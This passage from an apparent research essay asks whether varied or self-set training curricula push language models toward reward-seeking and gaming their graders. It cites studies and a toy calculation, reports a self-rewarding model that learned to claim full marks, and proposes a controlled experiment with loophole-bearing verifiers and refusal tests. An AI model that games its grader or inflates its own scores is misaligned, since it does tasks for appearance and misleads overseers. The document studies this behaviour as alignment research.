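People presumably chose most of the problems o3 trained on. If so, human-chosen tasks don't prevent a model from learning to please its grader. No one seems to have run the same test on a model trained mainly on tasks it set itself, so we don't know whether that training would produce more or less of this behavior.

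### Why varied practice may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that training puts on a trait. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

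A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1% more common, relative to where it was, in every round where it pays off:

weight after training = starting weight × 1.01^(number of rounds in which it pays off)

Suppose also that a narrow trick starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If all 1,000 rounds take place in one environment, both strategies earn reward every time, and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick earns reward in only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy earns reward in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as any trick.

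*Physics of RL*, an online essay, reports a similar pattern in a more careful toy model. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training environments are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The main condition, as a commenter pointed out, is that learning has to transfer between environments. If learning to read one grader doesn't make a model better at reading the next, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

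None of this makes a bad motive inevitable. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour equally well, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy, and it earns high reward wherever the grading is accurate. So variety in the training tasks probably favours general motives over narrow tricks, and grading errors then favour pleasing the grader over doing the task as intended.

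### What this could mean for an endless curriculum

Nobody has measured these effects in open-ended self-set training, so what follows is inference. A curriculum that keeps producing new kinds of task would provide the variety that, in theory, favours reward-seeking, but the effect depends on what varies. In Absolute Zero, the same Python interpreter checks every puzzle. The interpreter is hard to exploit and a model gains little by studying it, so the best general strategy may well be to reason carefully about programs.

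A system like OMNI-EPIC writes a new success check for every world it creates, and human judges often disagreed with its checks. A single agent that trained across thousands of such worlds would keep encountering checks with new flaws, and working out how each check scores it would help in almost every world. A self-play system that repeats itself, as R-Zero did, offers less variety and so perhaps less encouragement to seek reward. If the theory is right, fixing the repetition could encourage reward seeking.

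The argument also applies to tasks that humans choose. A laboratory that collects thousands of environments from different jobs also collects thousands of graders, and rubrics for office work are easier to game than a Python interpreter.

An endless curriculum would also be a very long sequence of training stages. Brown and Young studied more than 100 such sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the tasks strongly influenced which goals carried over. A machine that writes its own tasks won't necessarily make the features we care about salient.

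### The same questions with different marks

In two experiments, people kept control of the tasks but changed what counted as success. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave a small model 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and had it mark its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria. Sixty runs started from the same model, with two different wordings of the request for a mark, and all ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Another learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. These strange results occurred even though the model didn't set its own questions, but this was a toy project with no comparison group marked from outside.

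*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes one way this drift can happen. If two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can exaggerate whichever the model already used slightly more often. For example, a model that starts out a little distressed while coding could become more distressed, because the reward depends only on the code.

Rewards can also improve a model's conduct. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to reproduce OpenAI's results with open models. One model improved in fields it wasn't trained on and on other tests of alignment, and it became harder to talk into playing a bad character. The other models gained much less. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the fifth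 position, since training on tasks can apparently teach better behaviour when good behaviour is rewarded.

### The experiment that is missing

To find out what the source of the tasks does, researchers would have to keep the starting model, the computing power and the verifier the same and change only where the tasks come from. Absolute Zero's format makes this fairly easy. They could take programs written by people and hide the input, the output or the program itself. The result would be human-made puzzles of the same three kinds, and the same interpreter could mark them. They would then train three groups of copies:

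- **Self-set.** The model writes puzzles and solves them, as in Absolute Zero.
- **Human-chosen.** The model solves puzzles made from human programs, selected so that it succeeds about as often as the self-set group does.
- **Borrowed.** The model solves the puzzles that the self-set group wrote, in the same order, but writes none.

If the groups' success rates aren't matched, one group could learn more from its puzzles than another, and its weights could move further. The borrowed group, which solves puzzles it didn't write, is included because writing puzzles is also a kind of training and might itself affect a model's behaviour. Not writing puzzles would save this group some computing, so the researchers should compare the groups both at equal computing and at equal distance from the starting model.

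Half the runs in each group should have a known loophole in the verifier, as in Golechha and colleagues' experiment. Every ten steps, the researchers would send the models harmful requests. At the end, they would use Højmark and colleagues' invented documents to measure how much each model follows its grader. They would need to repeat the experiment with a starting model that has had full safety training. They would also need many runs per group, because Zhong's runs diverged so much from one another despite having the same starting model and questions.

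If refusals fell equally in all three groups, further practice of any kind would be the likely cause. If they fell much more in the self-set and borrowed groups, the cause would probably be something in the machine-written puzzles. If they fell only in the self-set group, researchers should look at what a model learns from writing problems it is meant to fail.
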